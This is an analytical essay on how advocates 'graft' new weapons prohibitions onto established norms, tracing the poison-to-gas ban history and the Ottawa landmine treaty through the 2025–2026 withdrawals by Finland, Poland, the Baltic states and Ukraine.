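# Framing and grafting: how advocates tie new norms to established moral prohibitions

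## What grafting is, and how the ban on chemical weapons drew on the ban on poison

European soldiers have regarded poison as a dishonourable weapon for centuries, and governments have outlawed poison gas for about a century. The two bans look like a single ban, since gas is a sort of poison and the laws of war forbid poison, so they must also forbid gas. Scholars of international relations use the term grafting for this kind of reasoning when it is used to win support for a new prohibition. Advocates tie the new rule to an old one that nearly everybody accepts, and hope that the old rule's authority carries over. Campaigners have since tried this with landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI now make similar comparisons.

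Gas is the case scholars know best, but its history is less tidy than the reasoning behind grafting suggests. When delegates met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the laws of war, they banned poison in one document and gas shells in another. The poison ban passed with almost no discussion, but delegates argued over the gas ban, and two governments refused to sign it.

### Norms, framing and grafting

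Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm therefore concerns what soldiers, doctors or states do if they want to count as good ones. Breaking a norm brings stigma, or disgrace, to both the practice and whoever engages in it. Some norms are so settled that hardly anyone considers breaking them, and nobody needs an argument to condemn a person who does. A prohibition that strong is usually called a taboo.

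Somebody has to push a new norm before others accept it, and Finnemore and Sikkink call such people norm entrepreneurs. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and promoted the treaty under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Much of a norm entrepreneur's work is framing, or describing an issue so that certain features, causes and remedies stand out.

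Grafting is a kind of framing that ties a new norm to a rule already in force. An opponent of gas can also frame it as cruel, as a waste of money or as a threat to children in cities, without relying on any existing rule. The term comes from a 1998 article on the landmine campaign by the political scientist Richard Price. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, explained why he chose it. Words like "fit" and "resonance" make the match between an old norm and a new one sound static, while "framing" suggests that campaigners could describe anything as anything. Grafting, in Price's sense, combines deliberate persuasion with inherited history, because somebody has to make the connection and can make it only to norms that earlier generations left behind.

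Finnemore and Sikkink make a similar point about what they call "adjacency claims". A new claim may do better if it is close to an existing norm, but the closeness is rarely obvious, so activists have to build it. For example, opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice female circumcision, because that name associated it with male circumcision, which many people value. The cause gained adherents after activists changed the comparison by replacing "circumcision" with "mutilation" and campaigning against the practice as a form of violence against women.

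The general claim that grafted norms do better has less support than its popularity suggests. Price presents it as a finding that emerges from several books on activism, and cites Amnesty International's work on extrajudicial killing, where governments accepted new norms quickly because nobody had to reopen the underlying human rights standards. But the same article grants some merit to the common complaint that researchers on norms do not examine failures. Scholars who mostly study successful campaigns learn little about how many failed ones used grafting too. The mutilation example is also ambiguous. Finnemore and Sikkink report a hypothesis, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people spread unusually well across cultures. If that is right, a norm against cutting girls had a good chance of spreading whatever the practice was called,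 though the renaming probably helped, given the order of events.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, uses the term "localization" for the process in which local leaders and groups rework a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and identities. Localization changes the norm's content, whereas framing and grafting change how people see the norm, and an outsider can do both without altering what it says. Advocates of weapons bans have instead generally wanted one rule with the same meaning everywhere.

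### The steps of the argument

The argument from poison to gas starts from an established norm, the ban on poison. Advocates claim that gas is like poison because it kills by toxic action on the body, often unseen, and bravery is no defence against it. They conclude that soldiers must not use gas either. If the argument succeeds, the burden of proof shifts from opponents of gas, who had to show that it does some special harm, to officers who want to use it, who now have to explain why it differs from other poisons.

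That last step makes a graft worth attempting, and the history of gas shows how far the burden can shift. It had barely begun to shift in 1899, when the American delegation rejected the gas ban and one of its members complained that people were already inclined to attach odium to the American view (quoted in Price 1995, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*). By 1915 the Germans felt they had to defend their use of chlorine in the trenches, but they could still do so publicly. Their defence, as Price and Tannenwald summarise it in *Norms and Deterrence*, was that gas was no more cruel than shattering soldiers to bits with guns and howitzers. A decade later, David Reed attacked the new gas treaty in the US Senate on the same ground, arguing that it would compel American soldiers to blow up, bayonet or machine-gun enemies whom they might otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed.

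Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s but denied using chemical weapons until the last year of the war. It then endorsed the general rule against them and pleaded self-defence. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price said that the Iraqis had, in a curious way, helped to confirm that using these weapons is aberrant even as they used them.

Grafts differ in how much they claim. In one version, application, advocates claim that a new case already falls under an existing rule. The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) does this in its preamble, which states that the use of gas "has been justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" and that earlier treaties had declared it prohibited. By this account, the signatories were extending an existing rule to more countries.

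Analogy is the weaker claim that a new case resembles one covered by an existing rule and deserves a similar rule. In 1984 an American senator told a hearing that chemical and biological weapons might pose a threat approaching the horror of nuclear war, which was why some people called them the poor man's atomic bomb. The senator meant that a danger of nearly the same size called for a comparable effort against it, not that nuclear treaties covered nerve gas.

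Advocates gain more from convincing people that an existing ban already covers a new case than from drawing an analogy to it, because they then have no new rule to negotiate. However, an opponent can defeat the claim that the ban applies by reading its text closely. An analogy isn't open to that objection, but advocates who use one must still win agreement to a new rule.

### From poisoned bullets to the 1993 convention

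Historians usually cite a Franco-German treaty of 1675 on poisoned bullets as the first agreement against poison in battle. The reasons people gave for such rules were not always humanitarian. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that poison made war deadlier without giving either side an advantage. A 1968 study for the US government suggested that monarchs had a more personal motive for opposing poison, since rivals often killed medieval monarchs by poisoning their food and drink.

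In 1874 a conference in Brussels drafted a code of war. As *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* recounts, the draft listed "poison or poisoned weapons" next to arms that cause "unnecessary suffering". No government ratified it, but later agreements at The Hague built on it. Unnecessary suffering is still one of the two general rules lawyers use to judge weapons, and it forbids weapons that injure soldiers more than military purposes require. The other rule, distinction, forbids armies to attack civilians or to use weapons that cannot spare them. A weapon can break one rule without breaking the other. A bullet that bursts inside the body causes needless suffering even though it may hit only the soldier it was meant for, while a large bomb dropped on a city may kill instantly but will kill anyone there, including civilians.

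At The Hague in 1899, the delegates adopted the poison rule without controversy or real discussion. Price takes this as a sign of how strong the norm already was, since nobody thought it needed a justification. Gas was assigned to a subcommission on limits to explosives and became the subject of a separate declaration, which banned projectiles whose object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and it ceased to apply once a non-signatory joined the fighting. No army had such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald think the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Alfred Mahan, the naval theorist on the American delegation, rejected it, arguing that until somebody knew what the shells did, "there was no saying whether they would be more or less merciful" than the weapons governments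 already allowed (quoted in The New York Review of Books).

The declaration's wording covered only projectiles, but in 1915 the Germans let chlorine drift from cylinders towards the enemy trenches. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, in its teaching material on the norm, describes the attack as a way round the prohibition. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war.

After 1918, the victors forbade Germany to make or import chemical weapons, in a clause of the Treaty of Versailles that rested on the premise that gas was already illegal. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts recommended that governments apply the rule of distinction to gas, as they might to high explosives, and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute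 ban on first use instead. The treaty never came into force, because France objected to its provisions on submarines, but others could still copy its clause on gas.

They copied it indirectly, in Geneva in 1925. Jean Pascal Zanders, who studies the history of chemical and biological warfare, traces the negotiations in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). The conference was about the arms trade, and the Americans proposed that its controls also cover chemical weapons. Delegates could not separate chemicals for war from chemicals for industry, because the same chemicals served both. Small states also worried that a trade ban would leave them without chemical weapons while countries with a large chemical industry could make their own. So the delegates took gas out of the trade agreement and wrote a one-page protocol banning its use.

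The Polish delegation, under General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, had meanwhile proposed that any agreement on chemical weapons also cover germs. Poland had lost hundreds of thousands of people to typhus, cholera and influenza, and newspapers were reporting rumours of a Russian germ-weapons programme. In the final stages of the conference, the delegation reminded the other delegates of its proposal in an impassioned speech, and none objected. This was an unusually clear example of grafting, because the delegates were ready to ban one weapon and Poland got them to extend the ban to a second.

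The Protocol took effect in 1928, and by June 2025 it had 147 parties. It prohibits using the weapons but not making or storing them. Most governments also reserved the right to stop observing it towards any power that broke it, which in practice made it a promise not to use the weapons first. The US Senate declined to approve it in the 1920s, and the United States joined only in 1975. A 1972 treaty banned possession of biological weapons, and a 1993 treaty did the same for chemical weapons.

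The main belligerents of the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Price and Tannenwald report that historians nearly agree on three causes: fear of retaliation, abhorrence backed by the Protocol, and armies' lack of preparation for chemical war. They argue that this stigma was also behind the other two causes, because it had kept gas from becoming standard equipment and had made its use a special threshold that commanders dreaded crossing. Their best evidence comes from the Pacific, where the Americans did not use gas even though it would have worked well against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels and Japan could not have retaliated in kind.

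### What the poison taboo contributed

Price thinks the old taboo on poison strengthened the taboo on gas but did not create it. The events of 1899 support the second claim. If the delegates had thought the poison rule already covered gas, they would have had no reason to debate gas separately, and Mahan would have had nothing to object to.

Zanders attributes the split to a change in language. Over the nineteenth century the word "poison" had narrowed to toxic substances found in nature, while "asphyxiating" and "deleterious" described industrial products. Governments had passed laws and signed treaties to protect workers and the public from industrial fumes, and Zanders traces the proposal to ban gas shells to those regulations. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* points to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as the delegates' justification. That agreement against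 small exploding bullets is the classic statement of the rule on unnecessary suffering. The delegates cited neither poison nor factories. If the gas declaration of 1899 was a graft, it was grafted onto the rule on unnecessary suffering rather than the ban on poison that people now remember.

The Geneva negotiations also indicate that delegates did not think the rule on poison covered gas. By 1925 the rule had been in the Hague conventions for a quarter of a century, yet the delegates concluded that no global ban on chemical warfare existed.

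Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues for a stronger link than Price does. Moon studied the imagery of poison in Western literature and in campaigns against contaminated food and pollution, and finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on a taboo against poisons, with its associations of treachery and invisibility. This evidence about feeling may well explain why the public found gas loathsome but not shrapnel. It helps less in explaining why diplomats signed particular texts in particular years. An older theory, from the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, holds that the aversion is genetic. Price and Tannenwald reject this theory, which is also hard to reconcile with the fact that generals and senators in the 1920s called gas the humane weapon.

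The association with poison seems to have supplied revulsion and a vocabulary, but Price's history attributes the ban itself to other things, including precedent. The delegates in Washington accepted an absolute ban partly because they thought The Hague and Versailles had already outlawed gas, and the delegates in Geneva then built on Washington. On this account, the most important graft was between one gas ban and the next, with each drawing its authority from the one before. These precedents were weak. The belligerents had broken the Hague declaration, Versailles imposed its terms on a defeated enemy, and the Washington treaty was not in force. The 1925 preamble overstated the existing law, since the delegates themselves had concluded that no global ban existed. Grafting can apparently succeed on a weak legal record when nobody present wants to argue the other side.

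Another cause was a scare started by groups that hoped to gain from it. After the war the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the army's gas departments wanted to survive, and in the United States and Britain both exaggerated what gas could do. In March 1921 the *New York Times* drew on reports from the army's Chemical Warfare Service to announce a liquid of which three drops would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas readily repeated such claims. When the alarm led to demands for a ban instead of larger budgets, the lobbyists reversed their position, and by the end of 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming public feeling on hysteria and propaganda.

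The scare was mostly about attacks on cities. In a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Price wrote that a key reason for the 1925 ban was fear of catastrophic gas attacks from the air, which made gas a weapon of mass destruction before anyone used the term in its present sense. The term now covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and, in the UN's 1948 wording, any future weapon of comparable effect. That fear drew little on the idea of poison as Vattel knew it, a way to kill one person secretly at a meal.

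The states that banned gas also saw themselves as a society of civilised nations, and the ban held best among them. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Italian opinion held that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In an article for War on the Rocks, critics of Price add that the European powers had kept quiet when Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s. They conclude that the norm is still conditional, and that attacks draw harsh words but little action. Price read the Syrian attack of 2013 more hopefully. Both sides denied responsibility, the outcry was far greater than over Iraq's attacks in the 1980s, and Syria joined the 1993 convention under pressure, which left six states outside it. The two readings are compatible up to a point, because condemnation can become universal while punishment stays rare. But the critics are right that advocates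 who borrow an old norm's authority may also inherit the gaps in its protection.

Others can also use the connection, sometimes in ways its makers did not intend. Western governments grouped chemical weapons with nuclear ones as weapons of mass destruction in order to stop their spread. Arab governments adopted the category and asked why, in that case, Israel and the Western powers could keep nuclear arsenals. Several opposed the 1993 convention on this ground. Price and Tannenwald judge that the taboo on using gas still became stronger, because the dispute had shifted from whether gas was acceptable to which other weapons belonged in the same category.

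Price concedes that singling out gas has also helped to make other weapons seem normal. By Price's figures, the attack in Syria killed about 1,400 people in a war that had already killed 100,000 by conventional means, but it was the gas that moved foreign governments to act.

### What to ask of later cases

The same questions apply to every later attempt to borrow from an existing prohibition.

1. Which feature do the two cases share? A comparison with poison rests on toxicity and treachery, and one with exploding bullets rests on the wound. Each gives opponents something different to attack.
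2. What rule carries over? The Geneva Protocol carried over a ban on use, and governments went on filling their stockpiles for decades.
3. Who guards the established norm, and do they agree? For gas the natural guardian was the Red Cross, and it agreed early. Its appeal of February 1918, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) still cites, called such weapons "barbarous inventions". Other guardians may fear that a loose comparison will cheapen the rule they look after.
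4. What do opponents reply? They may deny the resemblance, as Mahan did, or accept the rule and find a gap in its wording, as the Germans did with their cylinders.
5. What happened, and how much of it was due to the comparison? Gas had a scare campaign, a determined secretary of state and a run of convenient precedents working in the same direction, and few later campaigns have had as much help.

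## Landmines: borrowing from chemical weapons and civilian protection

For most of the twentieth century, armies treated the anti-personnel mine, a small explosive charge set off by a footstep or a tripwire, as ordinary equipment. Soldiers laid them to guard camps, slow down infantry and stop enemy engineers from lifting the larger anti-tank mines. Some officers had once thought buried explosives disgraceful. Near Savannah in 1864, the Union general William Sherman came upon a young officer whose foot one had shattered, called it "not war, but murder", and made Confederate prisoners dig up the rest. Little of that disgust remained by the Second World War, when armies laid mines by the million.

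Governments first agreed to limit the use of landmines in 1980, in a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol prohibited directing mines at civilians and required armies to record where they laid planned minefields. But it did not cover civil wars or limit how many mines governments could make and sell. In Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, doctors and aid workers went on treating farmers and children who had lost limbs. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as its coordinator, and called for a total ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a ban in Ottawa (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

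### Two borrowed rules

The campaign based its main argument on distinction, the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. A soldier with a rifle can check who the target is before firing, but a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it. It also stays in the ground after the fighting, when nearly everyone who walks there is a civilian. Campaigners concluded that no army could use mines without breaking a rule it already accepted.

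Military lawyers answered that the principle of distinction governs how soldiers use a weapon, and that a fenced, marked and mapped minefield spares civilians well enough. The 1980 protocol rested on the same view. Campaigners replied that in practice villagers used the fences as firewood, floods moved the mines, and guerrillas drew no maps. This was a strong case against most of the armies then laying mines. A disciplined army could still say that the case did not apply to it, and several European governments made roughly that argument in 2025.

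Surgeons from the Red Cross committee supplied evidence on the other general rule, which prohibits unnecessary suffering. A blast mine drives soil, clothing and bone fragments up into the leg, so surgeons often have to amputate well above the visible wound and operate several times. In February 1994 the committee called for a worldwide ban. Scholars of activism call such an organisation a gatekeeper, because other organisations and governments take up an issue once it has. The committee was also the traditional guardian of the laws of war, which made it hard to object that campaigners were misreading them.

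In a second, bolder comparison, the campaign's supporters called the mine "a weapon of mass destruction in slow motion". Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the cause in the US Congress, likened mines to weapons that governments had already outlawed, as did Human Rights Watch and a Pentagon official. Human Rights Watch, which had helped found the campaign, argued in a 1993 book with Physicians for Human Rights for a ban as complete as those on chemical and biological weapons.

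At first sight, landmines do not much resemble weapons of mass destruction. Chemical and nuclear weapons can kill thousands of people in a day, while a mine usually kills or maims one. Mines cause many casualties only because they are numerous and last a long time, and by that measure rifles would be weapons of mass destruction too. The reasons for the two bans also differ. The governments that banned gas were worried about air raids and relied on precedent, and none of them was thinking of weapons that farmers would dig up twenty years later. The ban on gas also protects soldiers on a battlefield without civilians as much as families in a town, so it does not depend on the distinction between civilians and combatants.

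Price argued that the comparison worked anyway. By the 1990s few people knew why gas was illegal. People took for granted that it was a barbaric weapon and that decent countries did not own it, and the campaign needed only that belief. Advocates can therefore borrow from a norm as people now understand it, even if its history gives the comparison little support. But they risk meeting an opponent who knows the history and can point out how poorly it supports the comparison. Nobody in the landmine debate wanted to be heard defending gas, so mine campaigners met few such opponents.

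Canada led the governments that wanted a ban but was reluctant, with good reason, to compare mines with weapons of mass destruction. Foreign ministries use that category to organise their work against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and adding three-dollar mines to it might have made it less useful. The label could also have strengthened the case for moving the talks to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where one country can block any decision. The United States proposed that move in January 1997. Canadian ministers mostly spoke of mines as a humanitarian problem, and the treaty also treats them as one. Its preamble cites the principles of distinction and unnecessary suffering but does not mention poison gas.

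### A ban without exceptions

The comparison with chemical weapons influenced the Ottawa treaty's prohibitions more than the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants did. An argument from distinction alone leads naturally to limits on use, such as fences, maps and timers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offered a stricter model. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons, and must destroy those they have. The Ottawa treaty repeats the phrase and most of the list, gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and allows no reservations. Both treaties went well beyond the gas protocol of 1925, which banned only use.

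The model mattered most in the argument over self-destructing mines. The United States had spent heavily on mines that blow themselves up after a set period, usually between four hours and fifteen days. If the timer fails, the battery runs down and the mine stops working. American officials argued that these mines did almost no harm to civilians after a war, and that a treaty should ban only the long-lived kind. The members of the CCW partly accepted this argument when they revised their rules in May 1996. They required mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, but allowed up to one in ten to fail.

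The Americans had a point about the "slow motion" comparison. A mine that lasts two days is not a danger in slow motion, and a timer would have been enough if persistence had been the only complaint. But campaigners also objected that such a mine still cannot tell a soldier from a civilian while it is active, that some timers fail, and that poor countries would not give up cheap mines while rich ones kept expensive ones. The comparison with chemical weapons gave them a simpler reply, that nobody approves a cleaner nerve gas. If the aim is to make a whole class of weapon disgraceful, approving one version defeats the purpose, because every army will describe its own mines as the approved kind.

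The campaign kept to this position even when it risked losing American support. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997. The American delegation's conditions were an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, an exemption for the self-destructing mines that the United States packed together with anti-tank mines, and a right for countries under attack to withdraw. Campaigners answered with the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". Most delegations agreed with them, and on 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

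A looser treaty might have placed some limits on the United States, the world's most powerful military. The campaign preferred a ban without exceptions, even though the United States, Russia and China would not join. It gambled that stigma would restrain these countries without a legal obligation.

The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, points out in a brief on the war in Ukraine. The delegates' decision to leave them out fits badly with the rule of distinction that the campaign had borrowed to argue for a ban. A bus can set off an anti-vehicle mine just as a tank can, so the same argument applies to them. But military value helped to decide which mines were banned, and armies valued anti-vehicle mines far more than anti-personnel ones. Campaigners had also chosen to concentrate on the mines that maimed the most people on foot.

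### Who had to prove what

In the CCW talks of the 1970s, critics of mines had to show that a particular use did more harm than its military purpose could justify, and only officers had the expertise to say what that purpose required. The campaign tried to shift the burden of proof to the armies. Once people regarded mines as the same sort of weapon as gas, armies that wanted to keep them had to explain why.

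The Red Cross committee pressed the point in March 1996 with a study called *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked on mine clearance for the UN, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the result. Minefields needed constant watching to be of any use, determined troops crossed them anyway, and the mines often injured the army that had laid them. About fifty officers from 19 countries endorsed the conclusions.

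A few weeks later, on 3 April, the *New York Times* published an open letter to Clinton from fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf war of 1991, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". Another signatory, James Hollingsworth, had commanded the American and South Korean troops who guarded the approach to Seoul, the one place where the Pentagon said mines were indispensable.

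The letter gave political cover to senators who voted for a ban, because they could now cite generals. But it did not settle whether troops needed mines. In July 1997 the serving Joint Chiefs and regional commanders, sixteen four-star officers in all, wrote to the Senate that their troops still did. The officers who had signed the letter supporting a ban were retired and no longer had troops to protect, and the veterans' group that arranged it was part of the campaign. Blagden's study was also limited because it tested whether mines had decided wars. Few weapons would pass that test, and a weapon that fails it can still save lives in many small actions.

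Later evidence nonetheless favours the critics, at least for American wars. In 2002 US congressional auditors reported that American forces had used about 118,000 mines in the Gulf war, nearly all of them self-destructing. The Pentagon had to admit that it could supply no evidence that any of these mines had killed, injured or even slowed down an Iraqi soldier. This does not prove that the mines were useless, since nobody had tracked their effects, but no congressional auditor had even asked for such evidence in the 1970s.

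### Counting mines and victims

The claim that mines were weapons of mass destruction depended on high counts of mines and victims, which the campaign could cite. The US State Department estimated in 1993 that between 65 and 110 million mines lay in the ground, and speakers were soon citing 100 million or more. The Norwegian Nobel Committee repeated that figure when it gave the 1997 peace prize to Williams and the campaign. Mines were thought to kill or injure 26,000 people a year, which campaigners expressed as one victim every twenty minutes.

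The first of these figures now looks too high. In 1998 the State Department lowered its estimate to between 60 and 70 million, and some mine-clearance organisations, such as the HALO Trust, thought even that was far too high. The early totals came largely from governments and local officials, who had reasons to guess high and no way to count the mines. Specialists now mostly measure the area of land suspected of being mined instead of estimating the number of mines.

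The old estimate of 100 million mines was probably far too high, judging by current clearance rates. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that pace, clearing 100 million mines would take nearly 900 years. Yet 32 members of the treaty have already cleared every minefield they knew of, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, as Global Rift reports.

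The casualty figure was also an estimate, which researchers scaled up from hospital records in a few countries. Since 1999 the campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, has instead counted recorded victims, including those hurt by other leftover explosives. Its total had dropped below 4,000 by 2013. The two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but few researchers doubt that the number of victims fell a great deal.

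Exaggeration helped the campaigns against both gas and landmines, and both bans survived the corrections. Governments had already signed the landmine treaty by the time the State Department revised its figures, and a farmer can't use a mined field whether it contains forty mines or four thousand.

### Other explanations for the treaty

The low military value of mines made a ban easier to accept, but someone still had to get governments to consider whether mines were worth keeping. Mines were cheap and old, and many armies could manage without them. The countries that refused to sign the treaty were mostly those that expected to need mines, for instance on the Korean border or between India and Pakistan. This gives some support to the view that governments agreed to the ban because they were giving up very little, and that the comparisons with gas and the appeals to distinction made no real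 difference. But armies rarely give up a weapon just because it is of modest use, and before 1992 no general staff had asked to be rid of mines.

The failure of the 1980 rules is another possible explanation for the ban. It explains why the campaign demanded one, since campaigners had watched limits on use achieve nothing for more than a decade. It explains less well why governments agreed, because they could have written better limits instead, as the members of the CCW did in 1996.

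Photographs of children on crutches made the issue vivid, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a half-cleared minefield in Angola in front of the world's press. Her visit came after Axworthy had issued the invitation to Ottawa and fifty governments had attended the first conference, so it could not have started the process. It may have helped in Britain, where a new Labour government came out for the ban in May. Images also need an argument to go with them, since rifles and shells leave amputees too, and nobody has treated photographs of those victims as grounds for banning rifles.

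Friendly governments probably had the most influence on when the ban was agreed. Campaigners brought the same evidence and slogans to the CCW talks of 1995 and 1996 and the Ottawa talks of 1997, with different results. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member could block a ban, and its talks produced only modest new limits. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other supporters then took the issue outside the UN process, to a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote and that only governments in favour of a ban had a reason to join. The conference agreed on a total ban in less than three weeks.

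The comparison suggests that the graft was not enough to carry a ban through a forum where opponents had a veto. The procedure alone would not have produced this treaty either, because a group of willing governments could just as easily have agreed on better fences and timers. The borrowed rules help to explain why those governments wanted a total ban, and they got it so soon because of the procedure.

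### Countries that never signed

Whether the gamble on stigma would succeed depended on how countries outside the treaty behaved. The political scientist Adam Bower examined their behavior in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He treated the United States as a hard test because it was strong enough to ignore other countries' rules, had publicly rejected this one, and had generals who wanted to keep their mines.

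American practice nevertheless came close to what the treaty requires. The United States has not exported anti-personnel mines on any scale since 1992 or made them since 1997, and it is known to have used only one between the Gulf war and the early 2020s, in Afghanistan in 2002. Successive presidents also felt obliged to have a policy on mines. Clinton promised to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that promise but gave up long-lived mines, and in 2014 Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea. According to Bower, the treaty had changed the standard by which other governments judged the United States, and American officials began to present their policy as another way to reach the same humanitarian goal.

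The evidence that American officials still answer the humanitarian objection to mines is stronger than the evidence that stigma has restrained American policy. The export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, although Leahy wrote the law and the early campaign pushed for it. The United States also fought no war in those years in which its commanders badly wanted mines, so its restraint does not show that stigma was the reason. And the policy has been easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which had promised as a member of the treaty never to acquire them. American officials stressed that these mines would switch themselves off within weeks, an argument the campaign had rejected in 1997, and that Ukraine would keep them away from populated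 areas.

Other outsiders have shown less restraint. Russia and Myanmar, which never joined, both used mines extensively in the period that Landmine Monitor (2025) covers.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No country had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. That year five gave notice of withdrawal: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months, and Poland's, the last, did so on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The withdrawals left the treaty with 162 members.

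All five countries border Russia, and all gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as their reason for withdrawing. They had been late and cautious members of the treaty. ICDS notes that Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia followed over the next two years, and Finland waited until 2012, just ahead of Poland. Their governments argued that Russia was not bound by any such rule, and that mines would help a small army hold a long border until its allies arrived.

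Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it was leaving the treaty, and military analysts said that this could help to slow the Russian advance, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). But if a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, the treaty binds it until the war is over. The delegates in Oslo had refused the Americans an exit for countries under attack, which Ukraine now wants. Ukraine says instead that it has "suspended" the treaty for the length of the war, which Landmine Monitor calls unlawful. UN News (2025) also mentions signs that Ukrainian forces have laid new mines, some of them apparently from drones.

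The war has reopened the question that Blagden's study seemed to have answered. Russian minefields did a great deal to stop Ukraine's offensive in the south in 2023, and Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that they give "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Those fields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may still lay. It is therefore uncertain how much the anti-personnel mines added, though the five governments judged that it was enough.

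Ministers defending withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty said little about chemical weapons and a good deal about civilians. When the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they promised to keep to the laws of war, including the protection of civilians. Finnish leaders said that their army would use mines responsibly. These governments accept the principle of distinction as fully as the campaign does, but they deny that it rules out mines used by a careful army. Military lawyers had made the same argument before 1997. Human Rights Watch replied in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal supporting the treaty. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

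A vote like that is hard to reconcile with a taboo. It is difficult to imagine the same parliament debating whether to stock nerve gas. Ukraine is a closer comparison because it has faced both weapons. In May 2024 the US government accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Ukraine tried to suspend the mine treaty but did not try to suspend the Chemical Weapons Convention. The landmine campaign borrowed the chemical ban's total prohibition, its requirement to destroy stocks, and some of its stigma, but the mine ban seems to have less influence on governments that feel in danger.

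Alternatively, the ban on gas may have faced an easier test, because gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and Ukraine would risk losing its Western support by using it. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, the years when nearly every member kept to the mine treaty were weaker evidence of stigma than they seemed, because few members had much reason to want mines.

Some of the stigma has survived, and governments still had to justify departing from the norm. The five that left followed the legal procedure, waited the required six months and explained their decisions publicly, while Ukraine looked for a legal formula instead of repudiating the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that a weaker commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring groups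 elsewhere to use mines again.

The latest casualty figures cannot yet show whether Eide was right. *Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84% of them were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Many of the Syrians were returning home after the war. None of these casualties were related to the European exits, the first of which took effect in the last week of 2025.

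The exits have had a quicker effect on production. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Finland is preparing to build a million mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the Finnish and Polish plans together at several million. On 24 November campaigners sent cars with placards through Warsaw, Brussels and Helsinki to ask both governments to stop. Euronews covered the protest under the headline *«Οι νάρκες δεν ξεχωρίζουν παιδί από στρατιώτη»* (2026), which means "Mines do not tell a child from a soldier". The campaign made the same argument in 1992, and now has to persuade governments that once accepted it and have changed their minds.

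## Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons: reusing the landmine argument

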